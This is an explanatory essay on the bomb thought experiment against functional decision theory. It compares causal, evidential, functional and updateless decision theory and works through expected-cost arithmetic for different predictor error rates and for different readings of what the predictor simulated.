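# Taking the bomb box in functional decision theory: should the choice be judged before or after the bomb is seen?

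## What is the bomb case, and what does functional decision theory recommend?

The bomb case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the part of philosophy that studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. An agent must take one of two boxes and can see a bomb in one of them. Functional decision theory, a recent rival to the two standard theories of rational choice, seems to tell her to take the box with the bomb, because the other box costs $100. Critics think this refutes the theory, since the act is certain to kill her. Defenders answer that the policy of acting this way almost never kills anyone, because whoever set out the boxes predicted her choice almost perfectly and put a bomb in the box only if they predicted she would refuse it. On the usual reading of the case, both sides are right about these risks, but they disagree about whether the act or the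 policy determines what she ought to do.

The bomb case comes from MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an informal essay posted on 13 September 2019 on LessWrong, a web forum that includes many of the theory's adherents. MacAskill, an academic philosopher, noted that his colleagues had hardly discussed the theory in public. He criticized the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later published a peer-reviewed statement of the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in the Journal of Philosophy. The theory is still disputed, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) counts it among the LessWrong community's philosophical mistakes.

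### The case in full

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes Left, the bomb will certainly go off and burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast which box the agent would take. If she forecast Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she forecast Left, she put nothing there, and the agent could take Left for free. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times (10⁻²⁴). She left a note explaining that she had forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

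An agent who reads this note and takes Right confirms the prediction, while one who takes Left shows that the predictor made an error, which happens once in a trillion trillion runs.

MacAskill also stipulates that the agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, she will never meet another agent, and nobody will ever again predict what she does. (Money would be of little use to her, so the $100 has to stand for some small loss that she does care about.) Without this stipulation, there could be ordinary reasons to take Left. Later in the same essay, MacAskill grants that it can be beneficial to be the sort of person who cooperates, or who refuses to give in to blackmail, if the same dilemma will recur, if later opportunities depend on earlier conduct, or if other people can read one's character. But this agent has no reputation to protect and no later predictor to influence,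 and her original predictor is dead, so taking Left kills her and its only benefit is saving the $100.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, uses the same device in a blackmail example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and she is certain that she will never be in such a position again, so refusing to pay could not serve as a signal to future blackmailers.

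### What the two standard theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, she maximises E(V | do(act = a), observation = x). V is the value of the outcome, and "do" marks an intervention, in which she imagines her act and its effects changing while the rest of the world stays fixed. In the bomb case, the predictor is dead and the bomb is already in Left. Taking Left would kill her and taking Right would cost her $100, so she takes Right.

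Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything she knows. She now maximizes E(V | act = a, observation = x), an ordinary conditional expectation with no intervention. She already knows that the bomb is in Left, so news that she had taken Left would mean she had burned, and news that she had taken Right would mean she was $100 poorer. EDT therefore also recommends Right.

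CDT and EDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, and otherwise nothing. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since the money is already in place or already missing. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that it is full. The disagreement depends on the agent not seeing inside the opaque box. Once she can see what the predictor did, her own act is no longer evidence about it, and both theories recommend the same choice. The same happens in the bomb case, because the boxes are open and there is a note.

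### Why functional decision theory says Left

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that has the best results, counting every place where something runs that procedure or accurately models it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act, so anyone who predicts the agent by modelling her is computing the same function.

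When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, though no signal passes between them. The chance that a cosmic ray might upset one of the circuits weakens this connection but doesn't remove it. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not connected in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the Paris buyer had chosen green. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

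An FDT agent uses this relation where a CDT agent uses cause and effect. When a CDT agent considers an act, she imagines her body doing it while the forecast stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. An FDT agent instead imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, and she changes everything that depends on that output, including what the predictor's model of her did.

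The formula is E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her map of what depends on what, and x for her observation. CDT and EDT agents condition on what they see, which rules out every possibility that conflicts with it. An FDT agent instead treats the observation as an input to the function, where it fixes only which output she is choosing, such as the output for "there is a bomb in Left" rather than the output for "Left is empty". Her expected value therefore still includes possibilities in which she sees something else.

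Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only after forecasting that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. When CDT and EDT agents see both boxes full, they take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The FDT agent asks what her procedure should output for the input "both full". If it outputs "leave the $1,000", the second box is full 99% of the time, and she can expect about $990,000. If it outputs "take both", the second box is full only in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, and she can expect about $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000, even though she can see that both boxes are full.

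The bomb case has the same form, but the input is now "a bomb in Left, and a note saying that the forecast was Right". If the agent's procedure outputs Right for this input, the simulated agent also took Right, so the predictor put a bomb in Left and the agent pays $100. If the procedure outputs Left, the simulated agent also took Left, so the predictor put no bomb there unless she made her one error in a trillion trillion, and the agent pays nothing. The choice is therefore between a nearly certain loss of $100 and a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death. Unless the agent puts an astronomical price on her life, the second is better, so the procedure outputs Left. Seeing the bomb does not change the comparison, for the same reason that seeing the million did not.

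MacAskill derives FDT's recommendation of Left by the same reasoning, which is easy to apply because his predictor runs a simulation of the agent. Elsewhere in his essay he objects that most predictors wouldn't need one. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English two, a predictor could do well by knowing the agent's nationality, and FDT would then treat the prediction as a mere correlation. A simulation is a very clear case of running the agent's own decision procedure, but the argument also assumes that the simulated agent saw a bomb and a note, which MacAskill does not say.

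Nor is he stretching the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had already imagined a blackmailer who can do $1,000,000 of damage, demands $1,000, and sends her letter only to people she expects to pay. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. Someone disposed to pay always gets the letter and always loses $1,000. Someone disposed to refuse gets it 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average. Their agent therefore refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that the refusal will cost her $1,000,000. (If the error rate rose above one in a thousand, the averages would cross and she would pay.)

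If an FDT agent's procedure in fact outputs Right, it is logically impossible for it to output Left on the same input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to have a different sum. To evaluate Left, she therefore has to reason from an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of how to do this, and they call this gap FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. MacAskill thinks that the closest world in which a sum came out differently would have radically different laws of nature, and perhaps no atoms. Schwarz points out that, by the usual rules of mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Despite these objections to the theory's foundations, its defenders agree with MacAskill about what it recommends here. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) accepts that an FDT agent takes Left,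 and disputes only that she does so knowing she will burn, arguing that she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one.

### The principle that Left violates

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each option would bring her should take the option with the best outcome. Expected utility is a method for handling uncertainty, and in such cases there is none. He holds that any plausible decision theory must respect the principle. The agent in the bomb case knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to take Right, but an FDT agent takes Left.

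One objection is that nobody is ever entirely certain of a fact about the world, and the bomb could be a dud. MacAskill replies that an agent is fully confident of whatever is part of her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty. The second reply seems sufficient for his purpose, because according to CDT and EDT, an agent who is only 99% sure that the bomb works still has an overwhelming reason to pay the $100.

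Leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem also violates the principle, and Yudkowsky and Soares had defended that choice two years earlier. But their agent gives up $1,000 and leaves with a million, whereas the agent in the bomb case burns to death to save $100. MacAskill considers this recommendation much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

### Policies, and two standpoints for judging them

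Defenders of FDT respond by considering the agent's policy, a rule that fixes what she does for each thing she might observe. In the bomb case, she might find a bomb in Left or find it empty. Under any sensible policy, she takes Left when it is empty, since it is then free and harmless, so the policies worth comparing differ only in what she does when she sees the bomb. In that case, a Left-taker still takes Left, while a Right-taker pays for Right.

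Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to choose the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior probabilities and to stick to it whatever she later observes. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also selects policies, although their paper compares single outputs to keep the exposition simple. Abram Demski, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's essay, said that FDT is meant to do well in expected utility calculated from the prior for the problem at hand.

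This way of judging a choice is *ex ante*, meaning that it uses the probabilities that hold before the agent sees the boxes and the note. Guaranteed Payoffs instead requires judging the choice by what she knows after she has seen the bomb and read the note. "Before" can mean before the prediction, when binding herself to a policy would cause the predictor to fill the boxes differently, or only before looking, when the predictor has already filled the boxes but the agent doesn't know what is in them.

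Defenders of taking Left judge the choice across all runs of the case. Someone whose policy is to take Left almost always finds it empty and keeps both her life and her $100, while someone whose policy is to take Right almost always finds a bomb in Left and pays the $100. On this view, the right choice on seeing the bomb is the one the better policy prescribes, even in the rare run where it kills her.

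## What do the numbers show across all runs of the case?

Comparing a Left-taker with a Right-taker across all runs of the bomb case requires the predictor's error rate ε and the cost of death D, which is the dollar loss that the agent treats as equal to dying. The comparison also depends on what the predictor was forecasting. We assume for now that she showed the simulated agent a bomb in Left and the note, so she forecast what the agent would do on seeing them. Other assumptions about the simulation can give other results. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is ambiguous on this point. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay that recasts FDT as a theory of what an agent should commit herself to in advance, removes the ambiguity by making the predictor forecast the agent's choice "when faced with exactly this situation".

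### The expected cost of each policy

With probability 1 − ε, the predictor correctly identifies a Left-taker and leaves Left empty, and the agent loses nothing. With probability ε, the predictor misjudges her and plants the bomb, and the agent dies. Her expected cost is therefore

εD.

With probability 1 − ε, the predictor correctly identifies a Right-taker and plants the bomb, and the agent pays $100. With probability ε, the predictor mistakes her for a Left-taker and leaves Left empty, so she takes Left for free. Her expected cost is

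100(1 − ε).

In this second kind of mistake, the predictor is wrong about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Nobody would notice, because the agent sees an empty box and takes it.

Taking Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb is what a Right-taker does, and it nearly always costs her $100. One critic on LessWrong thought this was an obviously better policy.

Being a Left-taker is cheaper ex ante if εD is less than 100(1 − ε). The two policies cost the same when

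D = 100(1 − ε)/ε.

With ε at 10⁻²⁴, the break-even D is about $10²⁶. The world economy produces roughly $10¹⁴ a year, so an agent would have to value her life at more than about a trillion years of world output for Right-taking to have the lower expected cost ex ante. Suppose instead that she puts D at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. Her expected cost is then 10⁻¹⁷ dollars as a Left-taker and almost exactly $100 as a Right-taker.

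D describes how an agent treats small risks, so an agent with a D of $10 million would pay up to $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying. She can still consistently refuse any amount of money for certain death, since money is no use to her once she is dead. The formula uses only how bad dying is compared with losing $100. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* worked through a version in which the note might be false and found that the threshold for trusting the note depended on the same ratio.

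### Less reliable predictors and smaller losses

If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and D is still $10 million, a Left-taker's expected cost is $100,000 and a Right-taker's is $99. Right is then the better policy even when judged before the bomb is seen, and FDT recommends it. An FDT agent therefore takes the bomb box only when the predictor is reliable enough for the stakes, not whenever somebody claims to have predicted her.

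If the predictor is wrong once in a million times, a Left-taker's expected cost falls to $10, while a Right-taker's is a hundredth of a cent less than $100, so Left is now the better policy. The two policies break even at an error rate of ε = 100/(D + 100), which is about one in 100,000 when D is $10 million.

The stakes need not involve death. Suppose taking Left when the predictor has forecast Right brings a $1,000 fine instead of an explosion. The break-even error rate is then 100/1,100, or 1/11, so Left is the better policy if the predictor is right at least 91% of the time.

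| Loss from taking the bomb or fine | Error rate | Left-taker's expected cost | Right-taker's expected cost | Better policy ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, D = $10 million | 10⁻²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | about $100 | Left |
| Death, D = $10 million | one in a million | $10 | about $100 | Left |
| Death, D = $10 million | 1% | $100,000 | $99 | Right |
| $1,000 fine | 1% | $10 | $99 | Left |
| $1,000 fine | 1/11 | $90.91 | $90.91 | equal |

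Defenders of Left sometimes give only the odds. Demski writes that an agent who follows FDT's recommendation in the bomb case has trillion-trillion-to-one odds of doing better than one who follows CDT or EDT. That is correct, but the argument for Left also depends on the size of the losses. With a 1% error rate, a Left-taker still does better than a Right-taker about 98% of the time, but her average loss is about a thousand times larger because the remaining cases are so bad.

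### Counting the agents

The same result is easier to picture as a count of people. Imagine 10²⁴ Left-takers and 10²⁴ Right-takers, who each face the predictor once.

| | Left-takers | Right-takers |
|---|---|---|
| See a bomb | about 1, who dies | about 10²⁴, who pay $100 each |
| Find Left empty | about 10²⁴, who pay nothing | about 1, who pays nothing |
| Total | about one death | about $10²⁶ |

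The single death is an average, with a 37% chance that none of the Left-takers dies and about a 26% chance that two or more do. The Right-takers always pay about $10²⁶ in total, and none of them dies. Counted this way, the Left-takers do much better, unless one death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

The result is different if one counts only the agents who see a bomb, among whom there is about one Left-taker for every 10²⁴ Right-takers. The Left-taker burns to death, while each Right-taker loses $100 and survives. At a D of $10 million, the death is 100,000 times as bad as the loss. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* relies on this comparison, arguing that the rarity of the situation is irrelevant and that agents who follow CDT or EDT end up with more utility in it than those who follow FDT. Both counts are arithmetically correct, but the two sides disagree about which one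 shows who wins.

A commenter on LessWrong made a similar calculation for two billion agents who go through the case every day, half of whom take Left on seeing the bomb and half of whom take Right. Each Right-taker pays more than $30,000 a year (365 payments of $100 come to $36,500), while each Left-taker pays essentially nothing. The commenter said the death rates are comparable, at one death every few trillion years in each group.

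If a billion Left-takers each face the case once a day, there are 3.65 × 10¹¹ runs a year. With a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death in each run, one of them dies about every 2.7 trillion years. On the stated payoffs, Right-takers never die. A Right-taker who sees a bomb in Left pays to take Right, and if the predictor misjudges her, Left is empty.

The mistake makes the Left-takers' policy look better than it is, because they accept a very small risk of death that the Right-takers avoid entirely. If deaths were equal, Left-takers would save money at no extra risk, and even someone who thought that no amount of money could make up for a death would have to prefer their policy. In exchange for the risk, the billion Left-takers together save $36.5 trillion a year, or about $10²⁶ for each death, the same as the break-even figure. Most people would probably accept that exchange.

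### Does one error rate fit both policies?

The commenter later withdrew the argument for a different reason. An error rate of 10⁻²⁴ might only describe the predictor's record over some large sample of people, and would then be weak evidence of how well she forecasts the rare people who would knowingly take a box that kills them. If Left-takers made up one in a trillion trillion of the sample, the predictor could misjudge every one of them and still have an overall error rate of 10⁻²⁴. Another critic on LessWrong similarly noted that a malevolent predictor could "mistakenly" plant bombs for Left-takers on purpose.

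The objection is right that the error rate for Left-takers matters most, because it is multiplied by the cost of death, D. The error rate for Right-takers hardly affects the comparison, since a Right-taker pays about $100 as long as that rate is small. If D is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the predictor misjudges fewer than about one in 100,000 Left-takers, no matter how accurately she predicts everyone else.

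No predictor could achieve an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ for every possible agent. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* considers an agent who always does the opposite of what the note forecasts. If the note always states the predictor's forecast truthfully, she will be wrong about this agent every time. She can forecast Left-takers and Right-takers correctly even if she tells them her forecast, so the case is consistent if the error rate applies to each of these two policies separately. The formulas above assume that it does.

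An agent might also doubt that the case is as described. Suppose that, before looking, she thinks there is some probability q that there will be a bomb in Left whatever her policy is, perhaps because the predictor never ran a simulation. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of at least qD. If D is $10 million, a q of one in 100,000 cancels out the $100 she would save. It is hard to see how anyone could be more certain than that about a simulation supposedly run by a stranger who is now dead. Another comment in the same thread concludes that an agent who is uncertain about the set-up should almost always take Right. FDT would also recommend Right to that agent, so this is no objection to the theory, but it does mean that FDT recommends Left only to someone who accepts MacAskill's stipulations almost without reservation.

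### If death is infinitely bad

The calculations so far assume that the loss from dying, D, is finite. If D is infinite, εD is infinite for any error rate above zero, so taking Right is the better policy. One critic on LessWrong asked why anyone should put a finite value on her own life, and a defender of Left conceded that FDT recommends Right to an agent who doesn't.

But an infinite D would also rule out most of ordinary life. Roughly one person dies for every hundred million miles that Americans drive, so someone who drives a mile to save a few dollars runs a risk of death of about 10⁻⁸. That is about 10¹⁶ times the risk a Left-taker runs in the original case. If death were infinitely bad, the driver could not justify the trip.

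An infinite D also prevents expected utility from ranking the options, because every option carries some chance of death and so has an infinite expected cost. An agent could avoid this by ranking options by their chance of death and considering money only to break ties. These preferences would be coherent, but she would have to give up everything she owns to reduce her chance of dying by one in a trillion trillion, and I know of nobody who lives like this.

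In *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, where taking the safe box means several hours of cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100, the narrator is briefly tempted by a similar view. Looking at the bomb, he decides that no amount of avoided cleaning could outweigh burning to death. He then admits that he doesn't believe this, since he would have been happy with his policy if he had been luckier. The paper says in a footnote that readers who would never have run the risk should imagine a less terrible outcome. This reply seems right, because an agent who refuses any added risk of death faces no conflict in the bomb case. Right is better for her both before and after she sees the bomb. She would face the conflict if the penalty were a $1,000 fine.

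### Do the extreme stakes distort our judgment?

Some LessWrong commenters complained that the case weighs death by fire and the end of all intelligent life against $100, at a probability too small for anyone to imagine, and that it would be clearer with money on both sides. A critic of FDT replied that a decision theory should also give sensible answers about life and death.

Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine helps separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the structure. With 100 agents of each kind and a 1% error rate, about one Left-taker pays the $1,000 fine, while about 99 Right-takers pay a total of $9,900. The Left-taker who is fined can see the fine waiting in the box, and she pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. Her choice still looks odd and still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but it is much less shocking than burning to death. The conflict therefore doesn't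 depend on the extreme stakes, though they do make the case somewhat more persuasive. MacAskill's claim that Left is far less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT is harder to accept once the bomb is a fine.

The tiny error rate may distort our judgment in another way. Suppose that, before looking, a Left-taker thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the bomb would be there whatever her policy was. When she sees it, she should consider that explanation about 10¹⁵ times as likely as a forecasting error. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* likewise advises anyone who meets such an unlikely situation in real life to rethink all her assumptions. So readers who feel that the agent should save herself may partly be refusing to believe in the predictor, even though the case rules that out. But this can't fully explain the feeling, because once the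 bomb is in front of her, taking Right saves her life whether or not the story about the predictor is true.

Philosophers worry more generally about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, define "Recklessness" as the view that, for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, getting some larger finite payoff with that probability is better than getting the first payoff for sure. In the bomb case, the disaster has the tiny probability, so this worry supports Left. An agent who always multiplies probabilities by values will pay the $100 to take Right if D is above $10²⁶, while an agent who ignores probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁴ will never pay it.

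### Does an average matter to an agent who chooses once?

The agent meets the predictor only once and will either burn to death or not, so it isn't obvious why an average over a trillion trillion runs should matter to her. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* points out that we have no reason to think the other versions of her exist. Even a very long series of real runs would not produce the average. Someone who had faced the predictor once a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10¹⁷ runs, with a less than one in two million chance of having died in any of them.

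This would be a serious objection if the only reason to maximize expected utility were the law of large numbers, according to which the average result of many independent gambles is likely to be close to the expected value. But another justification does not require repetition. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, she ranks all gambles by their expected utility, including those she will take only once. One of these conditions, continuity, applies directly to the bomb case. If an agent would rather lose nothing than lose $100, and would rather lose $100 than die, continuity requires that she accept some small enough chance of death to avoid losing the $100 for sure. Someone who considers death infinitely bad rejects this condition.

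People also weigh odds this way when they choose only once. A patient deciding whether to have an operation asks how often it goes wrong, even though she will have it one time. Demski's odds likewise apply to a single run, and the imagined population only makes the probability easier to picture.

An agent might still give extra weight to the worst outcome because she has only one chance. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits this by having an agent start from the worst outcome and discount the chance of doing better. If she discounts by squaring that chance, a Left-taker's expected cost roughly doubles, to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars with D at $10 million, which is still far less than $100. To prefer the Right-taker's policy, she would have to care about almost nothing except the worst case, which would also make it hard for her to justify everyday risks such as driving to the shops.

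So the ex ante comparison does not depend on the case being repeated. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only ranks gambles and does not determine which gamble the agent is choosing. Expected utility favours Left if she is choosing between policies before she looks, and Right if she is choosing between acts after she sees the bomb.

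## Does the result depend on what the predictor simulates?

The comparison between Left-takers and Right-takers assumed that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor runs "a simulation of you" and watches what it does, but MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. She might see a bomb and a note, or an empty box. Or the predictor might have been trying to forecast the real agent's eventual choice, whatever she found in the boxes. Which policy is best ex ante depends on which reading is correct.

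In 2019, a commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that UDT's recommendation depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she saw none, she took Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb must be in the one run in a trillion trillion where the predictor made a mistake. The real agent should then take Right, as UDT recommends. UDT tells her to take Left only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. Another commenter called the case underdefined, because the predictor both forecasts the agent's choice and tells her the forecast. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also calls the original case underspecified, refers readers to a comment by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, and drops the simulation as unnecessary.

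Dropping the simulation is reasonable, because the predictor's method matters less than what she is trying to predict. A commenter in 2025 imagined a predictor who carefully analyses the agent's brain instead of running a simulation, and thought that FDT would still recommend Left. That is correct if the predictor is trying to find out how the agent would respond to a bomb, but if she wants to know how the agent would respond to an empty box, FDT recommends Right.

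### Four policies and two simulations

The agent may find a bomb in Left or find Left empty, and in each case she can take Left or Right, so she has four possible policies. Two of them involve paying $100 to avoid an empty box, which no sensible agent would do, but they help show how the forecast works.

Suppose, as before, that the predictor misreads the simulated agent with probability ε, whatever the agent's policy, and that dying is as bad as losing D dollars. The table gives each policy's expected cost, with the value for ε = 10⁻²⁴ and D = $10 million in brackets.

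| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | εD ($10⁻¹⁷) | εD ($10⁻¹⁷) |
| Right if bomb, Left if empty | 100(1 − ε) (about $100) | 100ε ($10⁻²²) |
| Always Right | 100 ($100) | 100 ($100) |
| Left if bomb, Right if empty | 100(1 − ε) + εD (about $100) | (1 − ε)D + 100ε (about $10 million) |

The first two rows cover the Left-taker and the Right-taker. When the simulated agent sees a bomb, one takes Left and the other takes Right, so the predictor can tell them apart. Their costs are the ones already worked out.

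If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the Left-taker and the Right-taker both take Left, so the predictor cannot tell them apart. She leaves Left empty for both, and her rare mistakes put a bomb there equally often for each. They differ only after such a mistake, when the Left-taker burns to death and the Right-taker pays $100. The Right-taker therefore does better at any error rate, provided that death is worse than losing $100. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and death is valued at a loss of $10 million, the Left-taker's expected cost is $100,000 and the Right-taker's is $1.

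Someone whose policy is to take Left at the bomb runs a small risk of death and gains nothing, because she would have found the box empty anyway. There is therefore no break-even error rate here. The best policy to choose in advance is to take Right at the bomb, so judging the choice before or after she sees the bomb gives the same answer.

The last row shows how badly a policy can do when the predictor simulates the wrong scene. Suppose an agent pays to take Right when Left is empty, but takes Left when it holds a bomb. A predictor that simulates the empty-box scene will predict Right and put a bomb in Left, and the agent will take Left almost every time.

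FDT gives the same results. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, the predictor never computed the agent's output for the input "a bomb in Left", so changing that output does not affect whether there is a bomb. It only affects whether the agent dies or pays $100, so FDT recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do.

MacAskill derives Left from the claim that if the agent's algorithm were to output Left, it would also have done so in the simulation. This claim holds only if the algorithm received the same input both times. He seems to have assumed this, because his definition of FDT concerns the output of the agent's algorithm "in this decision situation", and an agent looking at an empty box is in a different situation.

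### Why the note adds policies

A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* thinks that MacAskill overlooked the difference between the problem with a note and the problem without one. If the agent saw nothing before choosing, she would have only two policies, Left and Right, and FDT would choose Left. If the predictor may leave a note, she might see at least three things: no note, a note forecasting Left, or a note forecasting Right. She can respond to each in two ways, so she has at least eight policies. The commenter objects to working out FDT's answer for the problem without a note and then applying it to the problem with one.

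The table supports part of this objection. If the agent could choose only between always taking Left and always taking Right, what the simulated agent saw would make no difference. Always taking Left costs εD in both columns and always taking Right costs $100, so Left would be better in both. The ambiguity matters only because she can respond differently to a bomb and to an empty box. (The table has four policies and not eight because the boxes are open, so the contents of Left already reveal the forecast and a truthful note adds nothing.)

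The commenter also claims that FDT would recommend Right under almost all ways of filling in the missing details. That is harder to accept, because nobody has a natural way to count them, and the version in which the predictor asks about the bomb is not obscure.

Another commenter in the same discussion explained that the verdict depends on what the note means. It might mean that the predictor expects the agent to take Right whatever note she reads. In that case, an agent who would take Left in other circumstances knows that the predictor has malfunctioned, and should take Right. Or it might mean that the predictor expects her to take Right when told that there is a bomb in Left. The commenter would then take Left, because the agent's response to this note determines the forecast. MacAskill's note fits both readings, because it gives the forecast as Right without saying under what conditions.

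The ambiguity also helps to explain an exchange on LessWrong. A critic proposed that the agent follow FDT except when the predictor has erred and Left holds a bomb, in which case she should take Right. Another participant replied that someone who committed to this policy, which is the Right-taker's, would almost surely have to pay $100, but conceded that this assumes the prediction is about what the agent would do after reading the note. Without that assumption, the participant said, FDT would also recommend Right.

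The critic's wording implies that the bomb resulted from a mistake. That is accurate for a Right-taker if the simulated agent saw an empty box. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the predictor correctly forecast that the agent would take Right and planted the bomb for that reason.

### If the predictor forecasts the actual choice

On the third reading, the predictor forecasts the choice the agent will actually make. But this choice may depend on what the agent sees, which depends on the forecast. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objected that this is circular, because the predictor must know whether the agent will read a note before forecasting the choice, but must forecast the choice before knowing whether to leave the note.

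The predictor can sometimes make a forecast despite this circularity. She can suppose that she forecasts Right, work out that the agent would then see a bomb, and check whether the agent would take Right. She can test a forecast of Left the same way, with the agent seeing an empty box. The number of forecasts that pass this check depends on the agent's policy.

| Policy | Forecasts that come true | Expected cost |
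|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Left only | εD |
| Right if bomb, Left if empty | Left and Right | 100p |
| Always Right | Right only | 100 |
| Left if bomb, Right if empty | neither | between 100 and D |

Here p is the probability that the predictor forecasts Right when either forecast would come true. Either would come true for an agent who takes Right when she sees a bomb. If the predictor forecasts Left, she finds the Left box empty and takes it. If the predictor forecasts Right, she finds a bomb in Left, so she takes Right and pays. What she pays therefore depends on p, not on the predictor's error rate.

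A kind predictor would always predict Left, and the Right-taker would pay nothing and run no risk, a better result than any other policy gives. A malicious one would always predict Right, and the Right-taker would pay $100 every time. If the predictor tossed a fair coin, the Right-taker would pay $50 on average.

The Left-taker's policy is better if p is greater than εD/100. With D at $10 million and the original error rate, p only has to exceed 10⁻¹⁹. A defender of FDT on LessWrong, who described p as depending on how "mean" the predictor is, made the same calculation for a life worth $1 million and got 10⁻²⁰. So unless the agent is almost perfectly sure that the predictor is kind, she does better ex ante as a Left-taker. If the predictor's error rate were one in a million, p would have to exceed 10%, and the agent would need to know something about the predictor's character to favor taking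 Left.

The contrary agent mentioned earlier takes Left if she sees a bomb and Right if the box is empty, so she makes every forecast false. She loses D if the predictor forecasts Right and $100 if it forecasts Left.

The commenter who counted eight policies worked out how often the predictor can leave a truthful note. The predictor is wrong about the contrary agent whenever she leaves a truthful note, so her error rate for this agent is at least the probability that she leaves a note times the probability that the note is truthful. To keep her error rate below 10⁻²⁴, she must almost never leave a truthful note.

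The other two readings avoid this problem because the predictor considers a fixed scene. If she predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, it doesn't matter that the agent would do something perverse with an empty box, and she can be equally accurate about all four policies. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem in the same way in their transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

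### What an informative note requires

Asking what kind of predictor could have written the note might settle the matter. In July 2026, a decision theorist who defends a modified version of FDT argued that only a "counterfactual" predictor can leave an informative note. Such a predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a scene that may never occur, whereas a "straight" predictor forecasts what will happen without visibly changing the scene in response.

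Suppose a straight predictor simulates the agent in the scene the real agent will face. That scene includes the note, so the predictor must write it before she runs the simulation. But she decides whether to plant the bomb only after seeing what the simulated agent does. The note would be the same whatever the simulated agent did, so the real agent can learn nothing from it about whether there is a bomb.

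The same argument applies to the open box, perhaps even more clearly. A straight predictor would have to put the bomb in the scene before knowing whether the agent's choice required one. The original Newcomb problem avoids this difficulty because the agent sees the same closed box whether or not it contains money. The predictor can therefore simulate the scene exactly and decide afterwards whether to fill the box.

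The argument also applies to a predictor who checks both forecasts and keeps one that comes true, as in the previous table. She forecasts the actual choice, and her note is informative. But to check both forecasts, she has to work out what the agent would do on seeing a bomb and on seeing an empty box, and at most one of these scenes will occur. She is therefore a counterfactual predictor too.

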